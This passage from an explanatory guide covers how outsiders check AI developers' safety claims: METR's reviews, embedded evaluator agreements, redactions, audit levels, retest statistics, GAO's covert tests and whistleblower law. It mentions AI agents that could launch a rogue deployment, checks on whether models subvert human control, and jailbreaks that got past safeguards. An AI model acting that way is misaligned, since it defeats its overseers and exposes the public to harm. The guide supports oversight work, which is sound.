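The original plan was a two-day visit at the end of July. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a third visit on 15 and 16 August. Nearly four weeks passed between the first visit and publication, so "a six-day investigation" would understate the work.

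OpenAI defined the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven specific questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had conducted its investigation, and its plans to prevent a repetition. The report therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI responded well to the attack.

OpenAI supplied all the main evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also commented on the draft,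 and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

OpenAI published its own account of the attack, which drew partly on this investigation. The investigators did not see that account beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit. So it would be wrong to write that METR verified OpenAI's report, even though both documents describe the same events and OpenAI called METR's count of the agents accurate.

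Critics such as Gyges and Bak-Coleman object mainly to METR's closeness to the companies it examines, and METR conceded that its wish to keep being invited had affected its judgement calls. Some experts told Reuters they feared that, without agreed standards or legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The scope of this investigation gives this fear some support, since a company with something to hide could leave it outside the dates covered.

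The investigators say in their defence that it was very valuable to arrive early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI's staff answered questions during an unusually busy period, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let the investigators run AI analysis at an unusually high rate. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

The defence is convincing for the questions the assessors were allowed to ask. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI filled many of them, and the findings were embarrassing enough that OpenAI can't have steered them very far. But the objection about scope remains, because OpenAI's openness about 26 June to 13 July is not evidence about what happened before or after.

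### One report on four developers

An assessor can reduce its dependence on any one company by examining several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

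METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was a clear improvement on arrangements that require company approval. But a few months later, METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol again required OpenAI's approval, so progress on publication rights has evidently not been steady, even for the same assessor and company.

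METR made other concessions to get the companies to take part:

- Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
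- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

These concessions limit what a reader can infer from what the report leaves out. It names only the four companies that stayed until the end, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and withdrew. If one had left because its results were alarming, the public report would have looked more reassuring than the full evidence. The lack of a ranking doesn't suggest that the four were equally safe, since METR avoided making one.

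A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which fairly describes a voluntary system. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should change the balance somewhat because a company will then need an auditor, though it will still choose which one.

### The dispute over what assessors may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised not to control what outside assessors publish. Anthropic's Amodei said that assessors should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published seven principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible when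 a finding would help attackers, but it also lets a company announce a problem and its solution on the same day.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, described much tougher bargaining in private. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. They discussed having their own employees watch the assessors, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

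Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to the two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to check and approve reports by newer partners until those partners are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports, and said that assessors were free to disclose when it had made large cuts.

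The promises are on the record, but the account of the talks comes from unnamed people who may have had a stake in the outcome. The companies' replies support part of that account, since Anthropic confirmed that it signs off some reports. A reader should find out which rule applies to each evaluator, especially Accenture, because Anthropic named Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, as an embedded evaluator only in September and is paying for the work, as Stanciuc reported.

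Companies that compete closely and may soon sell shares to the public can reasonably worry about trade secrets. But the most sensitive information is often the most relevant to safety. Details of how a company trained a model might explain why the model deceives people, and could also help a rival build a better one. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

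### What Anthropic redacted

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto publication and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted contents.

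METR's first major publication after this, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Older terms may have applied, since METR's list of past work includes a risk assessment from August to October that appears to be this one. It is worth checking whether the next assessment contains fewer redactions.

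Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason has merit, because evidence that a particular technique doubles the speed of AI research could help other developers do the same, and a faster race would worry many of the people who want the evidence published. Still, readers have to accept METR's interpretation of material they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

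METR tested one of Anthropic's own claims. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the published August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

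The two versions of the August report differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The public version said that the increase was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

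The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, so it was not a lie. But most readers would not have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic was unsure which side of the threshold it was on. Nobody could have learned either fact from the public report alone.

METR had criticised Anthropic more severely before. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the same part of the February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that a staff survey used in the argument was little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access later in the year. This is some evidence against the fear that an assessor will lose access after one critical review, though other companies might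 react differently.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst accidents may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and the danger often depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of that incident strongly supports it.

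On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce confirmed this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, writing that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

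OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the pilot plausibly fulfills the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge or is only late, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, but also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

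The four assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. That work may be very useful, but being announced alongside the others doesn't make it a check on OpenAI's claims.

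Apollo's task is the closest to testing claims. It will examine four of them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning.

The third claim is precise enough that a single confirmed counterexample could disprove it, but proving it would require a nearly complete record of internal use.

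Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe its own restrictions "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential.

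A further rule applies to conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it can confirm it independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since an engineer may have misunderstood something. It also means that an employee's warning may not reach the public unless records support it. An attestation is still the company's word, but it is a better source than a casual remark because someone has had to check it and issue it in the company's name. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could plausibly cover an attestation. A refusal to attest doesn't prove that the employee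 was right, although a report with several refusals on the same subject would deserve attention.

The terms of the year's main assessments compare as follows.

| Assessment | Access | What the company could keep out | What the assessor could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published in August | Six days on site | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether important redactions remained that the report did not describe |
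| METR on four developers | Internal models and non-public information | Any non-public information about itself; a company could also leave silently | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, published in November | A private risk report and other internal data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
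| Apollo Research at OpenAI, under way | Six people for four months | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, under way | Six weeks | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

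The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise before a model is released. If Transluce's public report contains no alarming results, readers will know only that Transluce found none in the models OpenAI had already released.

OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an option most earlier assessments seem to have lacked. The committee has authority over OpenAI's safety work, though it is not an outside regulator. It will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including results the public can't see.

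### How much confidence should an audit give?

Because terms vary so much, a reader learns very little from the statement that "outside experts reviewed the model." Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make audits easier to compare. Each level gives more confidence than the one before. At the first, AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems over a limited period. At the fourth, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

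Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

Few of the assessments in the table fit the scale neatly. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack resembles AAL-1 because it was time-limited and drew on deep access. But Brundage and colleagues define auditing as verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices against standards, and the investigators did neither for OpenAI's report or its response. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is closer to that definition because it tested a stated conclusion against private evidence.

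None of these assessments comes near AAL-4. OpenAI selected the records that METR and Redwood saw, and they had no independent set to compare them with. There is no sign that OpenAI deliberately held anything back, and its repeated additions to the data suggest the opposite. But the audit relied on OpenAI being honest about its records, so it is of limited use for deciding whether OpenAI is honest.

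The levels are most useful for correcting exaggerated claims. If a company announces that auditors have "verified" its safety practices, a reader can ask which level the audit reached and which parts of the company it covered. But a higher level can't make up for a vague claim. METR had extensive access at Anthropic and was still uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so more documents alone would not have resolved its uncertainty.

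### An outside test that agreed with OpenAI

Assessors can also strengthen a company's claim by reaching the same conclusion through their own tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating.

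The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded by doing original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

This is good corroboration because the institute used its own network and does not share OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate, since it must have safeguards in place while developing a model rated Critical, although a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers. The finding is limited by the test conditions. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The result supports a claim about what the models can do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using them.

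An earlier test by the same institute shows why that distinction matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly. The public therefore had independent evidence of the flaw but only OpenAI's word that it had been fixed.

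### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An independent, accurate assessment can still change nothing. The best evidence on this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

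The researchers classified 211 of the findings, fewer than half, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning who had prompted it, would be among the 86%. The figure therefore has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, and the true rate of response could be considerably higher.

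Companies have less excuse for silence about their responses to evaluators' findings than about security. A company can usually say "we changed the model in response to this finding" without revealing how, and the evaluator has often made the problem public already. Even so, a higher count of reported responses would not prove that the fixes worked. OpenAI, for example, announced that it had dealt with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but the institute could not confirm that it had succeeded.

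Governments did little more with the findings. Casper and colleagues could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They contrast AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

Until such procedures exist, readers can do part of this work themselves. A claim ledger can include a row for each adverse finding, with columns for the company's dated reply and the result of any later retest by the same assessor. For GPT-5.5, the reply column would contain OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the jailbreak, and the retest column would be empty.

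## What can be checked without the company's cooperation?

Anyone with an account can test a model that a company sells, whereas assessors need the company's permission to see its records. Outsiders can also read documents that the company had to file or hand over, and listen to people who used to work there. These sources cover fewer claims than an audit would, but the company doesn't choose which questions outsiders investigate.

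### Retesting a public model

Suppose a company claims that its assistant refuses at least 95% of requests to write scam emails. The tester first has to specify which assistant to test, because a company may sell several versions of a model under one name, and the consumer app may have different safeguards from the API, the interface that programmers use. If the company offers a dated version, called a snapshot, the tester should choose it. The tester should also record the settings, including any standing instructions, the tools available and how long the model may reason. A new account is safer because some assistants adapt to a user's earlier conversations, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out.

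Scientists often don't specify which version of a model they used. In the papers surveyed for *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), only 14% of the mentions of major providers' models identified an exact snapshot. Nearly a third could not be matched to any dated version, often because the paper gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". The access route matters too, because a developer's own API, a cloud company and a reseller may serve different versions under the same name.

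Next, the tester writes down the requests, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the pass mark before running any tests. Some replies will be hard to classify, such as one that declines to write a scam email and then offers a "sample for training purposes". A tester who decides how to count these after seeing the results can often reach whichever verdict they prefer. Posting the plan publicly, with a date, lets readers check that it didn't change.

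Because of models' randomness, the tester should run each request several times and save every raw reply.

### How much uncertainty remains after 20, 100 or 1,000 trials?

If the assistant writes the scam email in 10% of trials, its true failure rate could be higher or lower than 10%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

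The usual textbook formula works badly for small tests. For two failures in 20 trials, it gives a range from −3% to 23%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If there are no failures, the range shrinks to exactly zero, as if 20 trials had proved the model perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends alternatives including the Wilson interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson too, for tests of AI agents that operate computers. If *p* is the observed failure rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

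centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²).

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, the centre is 16.45% and the half-width is 13.66 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%.

| Trials | 95% interval if 10% fail | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.7% |
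| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.4% |

The 16.1% is slightly higher than the 14% given earlier for a model that fails twenty times in a row, because the 14% allowed for error in only one direction.

The company's claim implies a failure rate of at most 5%. Two failures in 20 trials don't contradict it, because the confidence interval includes 5%. Ten failures in 100 trials narrowly contradict it. Confirming the claim would take at least 73 trials, even with no failures, to bring the interval's upper limit below 5%.

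These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same request are not. A thousand trials might consist of 20 requests run 50 times each, and if the model handles one request badly, it will probably do so in most of the 50 runs. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, correcting for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. If the same factor applied to the scam-email test, 1,000 trials would be equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. Writing more requests is therefore usually better than rerunning a few.

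### Why a retest may disagree with the original

If a retest in December finds a failure rate of 12% where the company reported 4% in June, the company may have understated the rate, the model may have changed since June, or the tester may have used different settings.

Providers seem to change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) for more than four months to detect shifts in the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two providers replied that they could not share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

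A tester can keep the version of an open-weight model fixed by downloading and running it, though hardware and software can still affect its answers. For a closed model, a tester can ask a small set of control questions before and after the main test. If the pattern of answers shifts, the model may have changed during the test.

Sometimes the original model is no longer available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers returned to the eight model variants they had measured a month earlier and found that the provider had withdrawn four. They also corrected an earlier version of the study, which had called models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu "structurally" inaccessible. Their software stopped waiting for a response after a fixed time, and models that reason at length before answering could exceed that limit, so the test may have been at fault.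 The researchers could redo much of their analysis only because they had kept 293 raw results.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) considered 69 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, and those only partially. The other 67 were not necessarily wrong. Eight of the 69 could not be repeated properly because they didn't name the model they used. In a claim ledger, a failed retest should count as "contradicted" only if it used the same model version and settings as the original. Otherwise the entry should record the later test's result, model version and date.

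### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested four AI assistants in spring 2026 without telling the companies, and published the results in November. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the agency consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It reported them only as Platforms A to D.

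All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got past them every time with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

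ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. One success would disprove a claim that safeguards always prevent this kind of misuse, but it is almost no evidence of how often they fail. The Wilson interval is unreliable for a single trial, and a more cautious method puts the true success rate between 2.5% and 100%.

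The tests can't rank the companies either. GAO didn't name the platforms, and each was tested on only one scenario, so a difference between two of them might come from the scenario. GAO's summary also doesn't describe a comparison group of people who tried to make the same plans with an ordinary search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the assistants added. The estimate that they saved weeks or months may be right, but it is a judgement about what would have happened without the AI.

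GAO sensibly withheld the model versions and specific results to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to trust its account. That account deserves considerable trust because GAO sells no AI and the companies had no chance to prepare. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Checking that would require a new test, because the earlier one is not evidence about the assistants as they were in December.

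### Records that companies don't write for publicity

Retesting can check only a model's public behavior. For a company's internal conduct, some of the best evidence is in documents it wrote for its own staff or had to give to an authority.

In a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over internal documents, and some become public as exhibits. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a child safety case. In them, Meta's safety staff warned that the company's companion chatbots, which minors could use, were capable of sexual conversations. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected his staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The messages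 are strong evidence that staff raised the concern, because staff wrote them to colleagues at the time. They are weaker evidence of why Zuckerberg decided as he did, since a party to a lawsuit files the documents that help its case. The allegations in a complaint are weaker still, because they give only one side's account.

Companies that sell shares to the public must also file regular reports, and can face penalties for misleading investors. In its annual report for 2022, Tesla disclosed that the US Justice Department had requested documents about its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The filing is good evidence that the department made the request, but a request isn't a finding of wrongdoing. General warnings in these reports are less useful because lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. A warning that AI "may cause harm" rarely means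 that the company knows of a particular problem. New warnings are more interesting, and readers can find them by comparing the report with the previous year's.

Regulators' files often contain the company's own account, but lying in them can be a crime. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. A year later Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Someone who had traced the original claim to the regulator's file would have found an authentic document with the most important fact missing. Other evidence, including the car's video, exposed the omission. California's incident reports about frontier AI models are closed to the public,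 so outsiders can't yet compare them with other evidence.

People and companies harmed by an AI system may have their own records. Hugging Face's server logs, for example, showed when the July attack happened, without information from OpenAI. But a victim also has interests, such as wanting to look less careless, and its logs can't show what the attacker's developer knew.

### What can an insider establish?

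David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years there and was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That headline calls him a "safety leader", and Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) calls him a "safety lead", so a reader could easily conclude that he ran safety at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) more carefully states that he "says he led the writing" of the reports.

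A resignation statement made under a person's own name establishes that they left and what reasons they gave. Others can check the person's job and employment dates, and the company can reply. Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, and his criticism reflects on work he led, which makes it more believable.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI's habit of finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these were growing in scale. Outsiders can partly test whether the failures are growing by checking the public record of incidents. His statement that "the culture is broken" is a judgement, and colleagues with the same experience might disagree. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which could be true even if Robinson is right that it moves too fast. In the passages the press quoted, he criticised the company's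 pace and lack of care but did not say that the 12 reports were false, so anyone who cites his resignation as proof that they were is adding their own claim.

An anonymous leak is harder to assess because readers have to rely on the reporter to have judged the source's position and motives. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Eight sources are better than one unless they all heard it from the same colleague. Such a story is most useful as a lead to evidence on the record. Apollo Research later disclosed that it had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which confirms that such short periods occur, though not that they are typical.

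Outsiders can examine the exact wording of a leaked document, and the company may confirm that it is genuine. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit paperwork, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about this. Vox then published company documents that contained such powers and bore his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, and a leaked policy doesn't prove that anyone applied it. Until OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms, the silence of former employees was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

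### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety.

They responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all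 three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It gave no details.

The claim that OpenAI fired three researchers for talking to METR goes beyond the evidence. In this account, only Korbak linked his dismissal to METR, and he was describing what OpenAI had told him. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and about OpenAI's motive. The text of the policy, the messages and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases would help settle this, but OpenAI holds most of that evidence. It may also be unable to publish the messages without revealing the information it wanted to protect.

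The researchers said OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If so, the effect on evidence could be serious whatever OpenAI's motive, because embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Robinson resigned within days of the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no link between them.

### Whistleblower protection

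California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers from retaliation. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who reported what is being done.

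If the company punishes such an employee, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may therefore have little protection under the Act, even if the document reveals a real danger. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It can protect people who go public if they first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time.

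These laws encourage insiders to provide evidence without making that evidence more likely to be true. An employee needs only reasonable grounds for concern, and so could win a retaliation case over a danger that turned out not to exist.

### A safe harbour for outside testers

Outside testers also take risks. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. Terms of service often forbade jailbreaking, even to look for threats to national security, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. A private tester repeating GAO's experiment could have lost their account or faced legal threats.

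Klyman and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise by companies to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. The legal part would commit companies not to sue them. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension, since a company can stop a study without going to court. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection from many companies and from the US Justice Department's policy on prosecutions.

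The main difficulty is that criminals can also call themselves researchers, and a company's filters can't easily tell them from real ones. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and the rules could require testers to report dangerous findings privately first. Vetting would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them, so companies would also need an appeals process. Klyman and colleagues study AI companies from outside and would benefit from the proposal themselves, but readers can check their central finding in the companies' published terms. They published it in February 2025, so a tester should read the current terms before starting.

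## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove a safety claim?

Outsiders who retest a public model can't be sure that it is the one the company tested, and readers of an audit have to trust the auditor. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust, but only for claims about files and computations. They can prove that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the score is good evidence of safety.

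### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

A developer can therefore publish a hash now and the file later. Outsiders can then hash the file themselves, and if the result matches the published hash, the file hasn't changed. If the file is very short, the developer should add a random string before hashing it. Otherwise outsiders could discover a score such as "96%" by hashing every possible score.

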